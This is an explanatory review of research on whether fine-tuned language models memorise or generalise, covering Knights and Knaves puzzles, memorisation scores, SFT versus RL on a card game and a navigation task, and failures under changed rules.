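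Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose during the same training runs. Models that trained on one puzzle size usually improved on the others too, including larger ones. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, it solved 52 per cent of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90 per cent of those with four or five people. Memorised answers can't explain this, because there are too many possible puzzles. Training with reasoning steps usually raised accuracy further, although GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 puzzles with reasoning steps sometimes got stuck on two-person puzzles, repeating the same assumptions.

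The memorisation score, LiMem, rose along with unseen accuracy, but part of that rise came simply from the models solving more training puzzles. Suppose a model solves 300 of 1,000 training puzzles early in training, and still solves 120 of those after they are altered. Its score is 0.18. Later it solves 900, and 500 of those after alteration, so its score is 0.4. The score has more than doubled, but the model also solves about four times as many altered puzzles, and its consistency ratio has risen from 0.4 to 0.56. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments. The share of solved training puzzles that failed after alteration fell while LiMem rose, because the models were storing more puzzles and also getting better at variants.

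### Wrong answers and internal states

To find out what a model can learn from answers alone, Xie and colleagues also trained on wrong answers, which they made by switching the roles of a random number of people, at least one, in each puzzle. Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles when every training answer was wrong. GPT-4o-mini got worse in that case, including on easier puzzles, but improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

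Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B learned from the roles that remained correct. In a five-person puzzle, the number of switched roles is equally likely to be anything from one to five, so on average only two roles remain correct. Some of the gain may instead have come from practice with the form of the task, since the base model started near zero. The result rules out copying as the source of the improvement, because no training answer was entirely correct.

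GPT-4o-mini improved even when every chain of thought in the training set contained an error, but the harm depended on the type of error. Replacing one step with a step from another puzzle slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and shuffling the steps did more harm.

Xie and colleagues probed the internal states of a Llama3-8B fine-tuned only on answers, looking for signs that it had learned to judge claims about a puzzle. They gave the model a puzzle followed by a conclusion such as "Oliver is a knight", and recorded the output of each layer. They then fitted a simple classifier to separate 200 true conclusions from 200 false ones. Its accuracy was nearly perfect around the fourteenth or fifteenth layer, and for puzzles with more people it passed 85 per cent only in later layers. However, they measured accuracy on the same statements they used to fit the classifier. A classifier with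 thousands of inputs can often separate 400 points whatever the labels, so the near-perfect figure is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the model before fine-tuning, where the same procedure usually gave less than 90 per cent, is more informative.

They also tried to predict which of the solved training puzzles a model would get wrong after they were altered. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used the text of the puzzles and responses scored 0.63 for Llama3-8B and 0.79 for the version of GPT-4o-mini trained on reasoning steps. A classifier that used Llama3-8B's internal states scored up to 0.70. Which puzzles a model memorises is therefore partly predictable, but these classifiers are not accurate enough to sort individual puzzles reliably.

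### Other causes of inconsistency

LiMem measures how often a model solves a puzzle but fails an altered version of it, and memorisation is only one possible reason for that failure. This is clearest when the roles are swapped, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The fine-tuned models solved almost none of these puzzles, and the LiMem score for Llama3-8B was about 80 per cent. But a model that solved every ordinary puzzle by flawless logic and ignored the new definition would score 100 per cent. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models are biased by the ordinary meaning of "knight", call this alteration "somewhat adversarial", and rely mainly on the others. Swapping the roles is closer to a rule change, like the one in Chu and colleagues' card game, than to a small alteration of one puzzle.

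An altered problem can also be harder than the original. The puzzle generator keeps the number of people and the maximum size of each statement the same, but a new statement may force the solver to backtrack more often. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers in a mathematics problem also changes its constraints.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had annotators write two variants of each of 279 hard competition problems. One variant could be solved by the original method, while the other looked just as similar to the original but needed a different, harder method. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94 per cent of the originals, 95 per cent of the variants that kept the method and 78 per cent of those that didn't. Difficulty could explain much of that drop. To estimate how much was due to memorisation, Huang and colleagues read 20 of the model's errors and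 attributed about 40 per cent of them to it, mostly to memorised methods. In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit together is 1/12. The harder variant also requires the three to present in an order that follows the seats, which makes the chance 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced it to the original problem and answered 1/12.

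The same study shows why unseen problems are needed as a control. MetaMath-13B, which was fine-tuned on data derived from the benchmark's training problems, solved 32.3 per cent of those problems in their original form and 7.3 per cent of the variants that kept the method. On the test problems, it solved 5.2 per cent of the originals and 7.8 per cent of the variants. The variants were therefore not too hard in general, and the model's advantage on the training problems disappeared once the problems changed.

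Fragile reasoning is harder to rule out, since a model may use a sound method that sometimes goes wrong. The specific wrong answer a model gives can help separate this from memorisation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) slightly changes the meaning of a question and checks whether the model keeps giving the old answer, as would be expected if it relied on memory. In *GeoLaux* (2025), a benchmark of geometry problems, researchers changed the numbers in 159 problems. The models scored about as well as before and almost never gave the old answers. LiMem counts every failure in the same way, so it doesn't separate fragile reasoning from memorisation.

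The measure can also miss memorisation. If a model recognises a puzzle after its names or the order of its statements have changed, the stored answer is still right and the puzzle counts as consistently solved. This may partly explain why scores were lower for changes of wording than for changes of logic, although Xie and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the models understand rephrased puzzles. When a text is altered step by step, as in the work of Djiré and colleagues, how quickly the completions get worse is a further clue to memorisation. GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem broke down abruptly after small changes to the text, while its completions of a BBC article too recent for its training data got worse gradually.

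These problems also affect comparisons of training methods. *Logic-RL* used LiMem to compare RL with supervised training on correct answers sampled from the model itself, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Supervised training raised the memorisation score quickly and improved accuracy on unseen puzzles only slightly. RL improved accuracy far more, with little or no increase in the score. But the two methods differed in their data as well as in their training signal. The supervised data could include only puzzles that the starting model sometimes solved, and that model solved 40 per cent of three-person puzzles and 2 per cent of seven-person ones. RL could train the model on all the puzzles as it improved.

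### Raising memorisation deliberately

In the Knights and Knaves runs, memorisation and accuracy both grew with the length of training, so one can't tell whether either affected the other. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied the pressure to memorise while keeping the model, the data and the length of training fixed. Their loss has two parts:

L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharpened.

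The standard part is the usual next-token loss. The sharpened part divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which exaggerates the differences. If the right token has a probability of 0.4 and its only rival 0.6, sharpening reduces the 0.4 to about 0.017, and the loss on that token rises from 0.92 to 4.07. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore puts more pressure on the model to be confident about its training text.

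Zhang and Emami took 1,000 questions from each of five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they mixed 50 questions with their answers into ordinary training text, repeated those 50 many times, and kept the other 950 out of the training data. They did this with six models of 82 million to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on the seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Judging by the fitted slopes, it rose by between 3 and 38 percentage points over the full range of α. Accuracy on the unseen questions changed by at most 0.7 points in either direction.

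The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact levels, because the paper gives two quite different starting accuracies, 63.2 and 45.8 per cent, for the same small model on unseen questions from the same benchmark. The unseen questions were also of the same kind as the seen ones, and a separate test of robustness to altered inputs was inconclusive. One clear drawback of higher values of α was that the models' sampled answers became more alike. The models memorised dozens of extra answers without getting worse at similar questions, but they didn't get better at them either, so memorisation doesn't seem to have been what improved the models' accuracy on unseen puzzles in the Knights and Knaves runs.

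### Accuracy before memorisation

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, studied what a model can do just before it memorises a training example. They fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A problem has one right answer but many valid solutions, so a model that reaches the answer by different steps hasn't copied the training solution.

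To detect memorisation, they use perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token of the target solution. It is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and higher if the model finds the solution surprising. An example counts as memorised once its perplexity falls to a threshold p. Its accuracy before memorisation, measured at epoch m, is

min(highest accuracy so far while perplexity was above p, accuracy at epoch m).

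The table follows two imaginary training problems, with p set at 1.2.

| Epoch | Perplexity of both target solutions | Accuracy on problem A | Accuracy on problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

By the end of training, the model has memorised both solutions and answers both problems correctly every time. But its accuracy before memorisation was 0.8 on problem A and 0.1 on problem B, which suggests that it had learned to solve only A.

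Averaged over the training set, this measure predicted accuracy on unseen problems very well. When Kang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of data, it predicted test accuracy with an R² of between 0.88 and 0.97 (1 would be perfect), depending on the model and data set. Ordinary training accuracy predicted it poorly, since several models with nearly perfect training accuracy differed widely on new problems. Kang and colleagues chose the value of p that best predicted test accuracy, which somewhat inflates the R² values, but a value chosen from one to three training runs also worked on the others.

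The measure also predicted which training problems a model would fail after a small alteration. Kang and colleagues left the problem unchanged but started the model's answer with a phrase that wasn't in the target solution, such as "First" or "We know that". This can't make the mathematics harder, yet accuracy fell much further on problems like B than on problems like A. So a model can reproduce two solutions equally well while depending on memory for only one of them.

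### Whether the two processes compete

These experiments suggest that memorisation need not displace generalisation. In the models studied by Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) in *Reason to Rote*, the two coexisted because memorisation made use of the general method for solving the task. Du and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5 per cent of which had wrong sums. At first the model gave the correct sum even for the wrongly labelled additions. Later it memorised the wrong sums, but it still added unseen numbers almost perfectly. In about half of the memorised cases, they could read off the first digit of the correct sum midway through the model's layers, and the wrong digit replaced it only near the end. In a second task, removing an intermediate fact that the model needed for reasoning also damaged its recall of memorised answers.

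This order isn't universal. Du and colleagues point to grokking, in which a small model memorises its training set and generalises only much later, and they accept that enough wrong labels would destroy generalisation. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) deliberately has a model learn facts by rote before further fine-tuning teaches it to generalise from them.

The two abilities also appear to be partly separate in larger models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit to a model's weights that reduced recall of memorised text to between 3 and 16 per cent of its original level. Performance on logical reasoning stayed between 95 and 106 per cent. Arithmetic dropped to between 66 and 74 per cent, which suggests that it depends more than logical reasoning does on the weights used for recall.

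A model that memorises does not always generalise. *MatheMagic* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on altered mathematical operations, with 2,500 sets of examples for each. The model did well on its training data but largely failed on new data. The Knights and Knaves models may have generalised better because their task was easier or because their training data made the rule clearer.

Long training can also do harm that an in-distribution test doesn't detect. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B from epochs 3 and 10 of the same supervised run on mathematics. Accuracy on one in-distribution benchmark rose from 75.6 to 76.4 per cent between the two, while the perplexity of its reference solutions more than quadrupled. With neutral opening phrases added, the later checkpoint scored 1.7 points lower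 than the earlier one. It also scored 2.1 points lower on average across six other benchmarks, though nearly half of that loss came from one benchmark of science and mathematics questions, and on another the later checkpoint did better. These losses were small and uneven, but a developer who looked only at the in-distribution score would have chosen the later checkpoint.

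## Changing the rules after training: the card game and navigation experiments

An in-distribution test also can't show what a fine-tuned model will do when the rules change. Chu and colleagues based their conclusion that SFT memorises and RL generalises largely on tests with changed rules. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the experiments, testing the models at many more points in training, and reached a different conclusion about what RL contributes.

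### The two tasks

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards from an ordinary deck and must write a formula that equals 24, using the value of each card exactly once. Jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training. In the rule-change test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them.

Under the training rule, a jack counts as 10, so the hand J, 3, 5, 6 makes 24 by simple addition (10 + 3 + 5 + 6). Under the new rule, the jack counts as 11 and the same sum gives 25, so the model needs another formula, such as 3 × 6 + 11 − 5 = 24. The model's answer lists the cards, then their values, then the formula, so writing 10 for the jack shows that it ignored the new rule. A model that correctly writes 11 may still fail to reach 24, and this is more likely in the test because no card in training was worth more than 10.

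The navigation task uses V-IRL, an environment with street views of real cities. The model follows a list of instructions such as "First, turn left to face east", and at each point it turns, moves forward or stops. For this instruction, the correct action is to turn east under the training rule, which uses compass directions, and to turn left under the new rule. Both words appear in the instruction, so the new rule only requires the model to choose a different word when it turns, and the actions for moving forward and stopping stay the same.

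Each task has a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the model sees a picture of the four cards, or four street views, and has to recognise the cards or landmarks. These versions also allow tests in which the rule stays the same but the appearance changes. Chu and colleagues trained a model on black suits and tested it on red ones. They also trained a model on routes in New York and tested it on 18 other routes in nine cities, including Milan, Lagos and New York itself.

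### Continuing from a shared checkpoint

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images, as the base model. They began with some SFT on each version of each task, mainly so that the model would answer in the required format. They then continued training from the resulting checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using only the training rule in both cases.

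For SFT, they paired each prompt with one expert answer. For RL, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older alternative to GRPO, and they allowed repeated attempts. When an answer was wrong, the verifier added a short message to the prompt, such as "You failed this trial because your formula is incorrect". The model then tried again with its earlier answers and the verifier's messages in view. It had up to five attempts at a hand of cards and two in the navigation task. The card game had these rewards:

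| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct formula | 5 |
| Valid formula with the wrong total | −1 |
| No correct formula within five attempts | −1 |
| Formula with a number that is not on the cards | −2 |
| Any other invalid formula | −3 |

Under the training rule, if the cards are J, 3, 5 and 6, the model earns a reward of 5 for 10 + 3 + 5 + 6, which equals 24, and −1 for 10 + 3 + 5 − 6, which equals 12. Counting the jack as 11 earns −2, so RL, like SFT, pushed the model towards the value 10. In the image version, the model lost a further 1.5 for misreading the cards.

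SFT and RL received equal compute after the shared checkpoint. Chu and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about 2. In the card game, RL also processed about six tokens during generation for every token it trained on. It therefore used about 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 operations per parameter for each training token, against 6 for SFT, so SFT could train on three times as many tokens with the same compute.

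### Results under the new rules

The table gives percentage accuracy under the new rules. For the card game, accuracy is the share of hands solved within the allowed attempts, and for navigation it is the share of individual steps that match the expert's.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
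| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL gained and SFT lost in every row, but most of the gap between them comes from SFT's losses. In the text card game, RL gained 3.5 points and SFT lost 8.1, leaving them 11.6 points apart. In text navigation, SFT's loss accounts for 79.5 points of the 90.5-point gap.

RL's gain in the card game is also small enough to need careful interpretation. Jin and colleagues tested their models on 234 hands. In a test of that size, a gain of 3.5 points would be about eight hands, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores would be about three points. The model still failed on 85 per cent of hands after RL. Jin and colleagues also report that RL improved scores under the training rule by 15.3 points in the text card game and 27.4 in the image version. Less than a quarter of the text gain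 and about a ninth of the image gain carried over to the new card values. In text navigation, where the new rule required no unfamiliar arithmetic, 11 of 15 points carried over.

The near-zero scores for SFT in navigation may exaggerate how much ability the model had lost. The routes that Chu and colleagues print all begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two failed attempts. A model that kept giving compass directions would fail at the start and never reach the forward steps, which it might have got right. Step accuracy can also overstate how well a model navigates. In the image version, the RL model chose 45 per cent of the steps correctly under the new rule, but neither method completed more than 1 per cent of whole routes.

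In the sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the new card rule, the task description sets the face cards at 11, 12 and 13, but a line about the output format still sets them at 10. This could be an error in the printed example, since the template that Jin and colleagues reproduce has a placeholder at that point. If the real test prompts contained both values, a model that wrote 10 would have been following one of two contradictory instructions.

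### New colours and new cities

RL's gains were much larger when only the appearance changed. On red cards, success rose from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent with RL and fell to 13.7 per cent with more SFT. On the routes in nine cities, it rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent with RL and fell to 11.1 per cent with SFT. The previous best result on those routes was 44.0 per cent, from a system that used a closed OpenAI model and specially designed prompts.

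With only 18 routes, these percentages correspond to 3 routes at the shared checkpoint, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT. SFT's decline of one route is no evidence of harm, but RL's gain of 11 is far too large to be chance. A smaller improvement in skill could still produce that gain, because the model has to get every step of a route right. On ten-step routes, a model that chooses each step correctly 84 per cent of the time finishes about 17 per cent of them, and a model that is correct 97.5 per cent of the time finishes about 78 per cent.

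The comparison on red cards has a different weakness, because SFT did badly at the image card game even under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, and none got much above 30 per cent success. For RL they tried two learning rates and easily found a suitable one. During training, RL made the model better at recognising the cards, whereas SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT focused on the reasoning tokens, which outnumber the tokens that name the cards. Because the SFT model hadn't learned the game with black cards, its score on red cards can't be used to separate poor transfer from poor learning.

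### Repeated attempts and the starting point

Chu and colleagues also varied the number of attempts that RL allowed in the text card game, keeping total compute the same. The gains under the new rule were:

| Maximum attempts | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.99 |

They conclude that more verification improves generalisation. Almost all of RL's benefit in this game seems to depend on the chance to see a failure and try again. RL hardly helped in the run with one attempt, which is the closest to ordinary SFT because the model answers only once, but it didn't do the damage that SFT did. A hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the gains with more attempts could include better use of feedback as well as better arithmetic.

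RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in the text card game, no run improved. The model tended to write long, unstructured answers. In one case it began a Python program to search for a formula and ran out of space before finishing. The verifier could find no answer to reward. Chu and colleagues don't think this contradicts DeepSeek's success with RL alone, because the base models differed.

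Too much SFT caused the opposite problem. When RL started from an SFT checkpoint that chose fewer than 1 per cent of navigation steps correctly under the new rule, it could not restore accuracy, and the model continued to give compass directions. This failure is not surprising, because RL under the compass rule would have rewarded those directions.

### What RL received that SFT did not

The two runs shared the same base model, starting checkpoint, training rule and compute budget, but they differed in more than the training signal. In RL, the model trained on its own answers, including its mistakes, and it saw the verifier's messages and could try again. Near misses and invalid formulas received different rewards. In the main experiments, SFT used single prompts with expert answers and no failed attempts. The tests allowed several attempts with feedback, so the SFT model faced a kind of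 prompt it had not been trained on.

Chu and colleagues controlled for this last difference by running SFT on card-game prompts that already contained errors and verifier messages, followed by a correct answer. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, which they attribute to the nature of SFT rather than to the data. The control makes unfamiliar prompts an unlikely cause of the decline, but it doesn't support the broader conclusion about SFT. The prompts still stated only one rule, and later researchers who varied the prompts got different results.

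SFT and RL also treat alternative correct answers differently. If the expert answer for J, 3, 5, 6 is 10 + 3 + 5 + 6, the SFT loss favours that string over the equally correct 3 + 5 + 6 + 10, whereas a verifier rewards both. Jin and colleagues think this is one reason RL gives better guidance on problems with many solutions. This explanation fits the card game better than navigation, where SFT's performance dropped most even though each step normally has only one correct action.

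### Performance at each SFT checkpoint

A comparison of final models can't show when the loss occurred. Jin and colleagues therefore followed performance throughout SFT, using Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B and the text version of the card game. They updated all the weights and used the same change of rule. They ran SFT to checkpoint 1,100 for Llama and 800 for Qwen, and then applied RL with PPO. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier version of the study, give the success rates under the new rule:

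| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | Final SFT checkpoint | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.52 (checkpoint 140) | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen | 19.67 (checkpoint 120) | 17.09 | 19.66 |

Accuracy under the new rule rose early in SFT and then fell. RL restored three quarters of the lost accuracy in Llama and nearly all of it in Qwen, but did not exceed the best SFT checkpoint in either model. This suggests that RL mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost during SFT. Jin and colleagues point out that RL looks like the method that generalises if one compares only the last two columns.

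The Llama result is stronger than the Qwen result. On 234 hands, Llama's success rates correspond to 41, 21 and 36 solved hands, and Qwen's to 46, 40 and 46. Qwen's difference of six hands could easily be chance. The peak is probably a little too high, because Jin and colleagues chose the best of many noisy measurements. Between checkpoints 100 and 150, Llama's score moved between 15.0 and 17.5 per cent, and its score after RL was 15.4. RL may therefore have restored Llama almost fully, and these figures give little evidence of a real gap between the RL model and the best SFT checkpoints.

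The peak would have been hard to find without a test under the new rule, because loss on held-out hands under the training rule kept falling after the peak and accuracy kept rising. By the usual standard, the model was not overfitting. Jin and colleagues call the decline "OOD forgetting" to distinguish it from overfitting.

They also counted the errors in Llama's attempts under the new rule during early SFT. The table gives selected checkpoints, with figures in per cent. An attempt can have more than one kind of error.

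| Checkpoint | Hands solved | Attempts in an invalid format | Attempts with wrong numbers | Attempts without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 80.1 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 63.7 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 91.1 |
| 100 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 87.8 |
| 140 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 90.1 |
| 150 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 |

Much of the initial rise came from learning the answer format, which the model had mastered by checkpoint 50. Jin and colleagues attribute the further rise to better arithmetic. Over the same period, the model's loss on correct answers for the new rule got worse, even though it solved more hands. According to Jin and colleagues, the model increasingly read the jack as 10, which raises the loss sharply, but got better at finding a formula when it read the jack as 11.

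The error counts support only part of this. Wrong numbers did not become more common between checkpoints 50 and 150, and nearly all failed attempts lacked a solution. At its best, the model therefore seems to have been limited mainly by arithmetic with the new values. The counts end at checkpoint 150, long before the low point at 1,100, so they don't show whether the later decline came from arithmetic or from a return to the old rule.

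### Where RL can repair the damage

Jin and colleagues also started RL from many Llama checkpoints, from 0 to 1,600. RL improved accuracy under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where the SFT model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of hands under the training rule. For Qwen the upper limit was around checkpoint 800. They argue that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures. With Llama, too few answers earned a positive reward before checkpoint 420, and too few earned a negative one after 1,200. GRPO has a similar problem when every rollout in a group gets the same reward.

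Jin and colleagues also measured the advantages that PPO calculated at each starting point. In the range where RL worked, the advantages were spread fairly evenly, while outside it they tended to bunch around a few values. This fits the explanation, but the researchers set the numerical limits for a good spread after seeing which runs succeeded. A test on a new task would show whether the limits can predict success.

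When RL started without SFT or from a very early checkpoint, the reward sometimes rose while success stayed flat, which can happen when rewards are graded. In Chu and colleagues' card game, a model that moves from invalid formulas to valid ones with the wrong total raises its reward from −3 to −1 without solving any problems.

RL also did some harm. It slightly lowered Llama's accuracy under the training rule, and Jin and colleagues report that further RL reduced accuracy under both rules. When to stop RL therefore matters too, because a long enough run could have made RL look worse than a well-chosen SFT checkpoint.

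The general pattern also appeared in text navigation and in a third task, in which the models learned to find the rank of a matrix and then had to calculate determinants. It held when Jin and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO, though GRPO did better than PPO under the training rule and worse under the new one. They also tested the models on five benchmarks very different from these tasks. ARC-Challenge contains school-level science questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, IFEval tests instruction following, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. Each cell gives the score in per cent at the best SFT checkpoint, at the final SFT checkpoint and after RL.

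| Benchmark | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 80, 70, 80 | 92, 88, 88 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81, 62, 69 | 79, 73, 75 |
| GPQA | 44, 32, 44 | 44, 42, 44 |
| IFEval | 27, 27, 27 | 63, 67, 70 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46, 36, 37 | 73, 66, 66 |

SFT lowered most of these scores, and RL reversed the losses unevenly. It restored everything Llama had lost on the science questions, about a third of the loss on CommonsenseQA and only one of the ten points lost on MMLU-Pro. Qwen's IFEval score rose late in SFT and again during RL, so it did not follow the pattern of an early peak and later recovery. "RL heals forgetting" therefore describes Llama's card game results better than it describes these benchmarks as a whole.

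### Changes in the weights

To find out what SFT damaged and RL repaired, Jin and colleagues examined the models' weight matrices. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition separates it into three parts,

W = U Σ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are directions in the input, and the columns of U are the matching directions in the output. Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches an input along each direction. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 might turn the input (1, 0) into (3, 0). If fine-tuning rotates the matrix's output directions by 30 degrees, the same input becomes about (2.6, 1.5). The singular values and the output's length are unchanged, but the next layer receives a different vector.

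The singular values barely changed in either kind of fine-tuning, by at most about 0.005, and restoring the earlier values had almost no effect on performance. Restoring the earlier directions had a large effect in Llama, where doing so in the first ten or last five layers recovered some of the accuracy that SFT had lost under the new rule. The effect in Qwen was much smaller. Jin and colleagues conclude that forgetting and repair happen through rotation of these directions.

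In the earlier version of the study, Jin and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took a model after RL and gave it the directions from the SFT model. Llama's success under the new rule fell from 16.2 to 10.6 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 19.8 to 19.0. They regard this as causal evidence that RL's directions produce its advantage. But if the singular values are almost the same in both models, the edited matrix is

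U_SFT Σ_RL V_SFTᵀ ≈ U_SFT Σ_SFT V_SFTᵀ = W_SFT.

The edit therefore nearly replaces the RL weights with the SFT weights, so the edited model should perform like the SFT model. The result confirms that singular values matter little, but it doesn't show which rotations cause forgetting or why RL's rotations help.

The angles don't settle this either. Jin and colleagues measured how far one matrix had rotated from its state before fine-tuning, and the results after SFT and after the subsequent RL coincided. They leave the difference between the two patterns as an open question. Better evidence that rotation matters comes from *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which Jin, Ni and colleagues added a penalty to SFT that discourages rotation of the most important directions. Across Llama and Qwen models trained on mathematics, this gave a better balance of in-distribution and OOD performance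 than ordinary SFT, and good starting points for RL. Limiting rotation can reduce the harm, but any method that keeps the weights close to their starting point might also do so.

### Repair or a new general rule

These results weaken the claim that RL teaches a general rule that SFT can't. In the text card game, SFT alone performed as well under the new rule as SFT followed by RL, if training stopped early. But choosing when to stop requires testing under the new rule, and developers often won't know which rule will change. Jin and colleagues compare RL to automatic methods for limiting overfitting, because RL recovers lost performance without a search for the best checkpoint.

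The argument does not account for everything that Chu and colleagues found. They measured RL's gains from the shared checkpoint, so RL improved on its own starting point as well as on the final SFT model. If that checkpoint came after the peak of the SFT curve, RL could have been restoring a lost ability. If it came before, RL was improving an ability that SFT had not yet fully developed, and a little more SFT might have done the same. The checkpoint's score of 11.5 per cent in the text card game fits either case, because Llama passed through a similar score twice in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, once on the way up, near checkpoint 50, and once on the way down.

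"Repair" also describes the change in the score better than the change in the model. Jin and colleagues compared internal states and found that RL moved the model slightly further from the best SFT checkpoint, not back towards it. RL also recovered accuracy in games where face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, although its rewards came only from games where they counted as 10, so the model could not have learned the new values from those rewards. More plausibly, RL made the model better at searching for formulas and preserved or revived its ability to take card values from the prompt.

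The experiments on early SFT checkpoints used only text, so they do not show whether an early checkpoint could have matched RL on red cards or in new cities, where the gains from RL were largest.

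## Ignored instructions or missing skill: why supervised models fail when rules change

A model that fails under a changed rule may lack the skill the task needs, or it may have the skill but apply it under the old rule. Either would produce the low success rates that Chu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues measured. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, built tests to distinguish the two causes and concluded that much of the apparent failure of SFT comes from ignored instructions. Their results support this for a puzzle game in which the names of the moves change. For the original card rule, with face cards at 11, 12 and 13, their results point mainly to a missing skill.

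### Renamed moves and revalued cards

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model chooses one move at a time and succeeds if every box reaches a marked square within 30 steps. During training, the moves are called Up, Down, Left and Right. The test puzzles are no harder than the training puzzles, but the prompt renames the moves as the digits 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or a mixed set in which an asterisk means up, an ampersand means down, 1 means left and M means right.

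The second task is GeneralPoints, the card game from Chu and colleagues. Face cards again count as 10 in training. In the tests, all three face cards either share a single value (5, 7 or 12) or follow the original test rule, in which the jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on two datasets without reasoning steps. One had 3,981 Sokoban positions on a 6 × 6 grid with one box, each paired with the next move of a solution found by a search program. The other had 10,000 card-game hands from Chu and colleagues' data. SFT on these answers reproduced the earlier findings. Success under new instructions usually rose briefly and then fell to almost nothing, while the models still did well under the training instructions. However, Qwen kept some of its success in the card game under the new card values.

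### Scoring by the old rule

Lin and colleagues first measured validity, which is whether an answer obeys the stated rule. A Sokoban move is valid if the prompt lists its name, even if it is a bad move. A card answer is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values and forms a legal formula, even if the total isn't 24. Validity was high early in SFT and then dropped quickly, except for Qwen in the card game, where it stayed moderate. The models could therefore follow such instructions at first, but lost much of that ability as they trained on a single rule.

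Low validity doesn't show what the model is doing instead. To find out, Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments, which state a new rule in the prompt but score the answers by the old one. Suppose the hand is J, 3, 5, 6 and the prompt sets the jack at 5:

| Answer | Valid | Correct under the stated rule | Correct in the fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 + 5) × 3 − 6 = 24 | Yes | Yes | No |
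| 10 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 24 | No | No | Yes |
| 5 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 19 | Yes | No | No |

A model can succeed in the fake environment only by ignoring the new rule. The next table gives percentage success rates after SFT on answers alone. The new rule in Sokoban is the set of digits, and in the card game it is that face cards count as 5.

| Model and game | Training rule | New rule | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
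| Qwen, Sokoban | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama, cards | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| Qwen, cards | 61 | 23 | 1 |

Solving a Sokoban puzzle takes a series of good moves, and a model without the skill couldn't do that 93 per cent of the time, whichever words it used for the moves. Qwen can therefore still play, but it writes "Up" where the prompt asks for "1". It scores zero under the new rule because it ignores the instruction, so the score doesn't measure its planning. Llama behaved the same way in both games.

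A low fake score is harder to interpret, because a model can get a low score either by following the new rule or by being unable to play at all. Qwen's fake score of 1 per cent in the card game shows that it did not simply keep counting face cards as 10. Many of its answers were valid, but it solved only 23 per cent of the hands, so it probably often used the right values and failed to reach 24.

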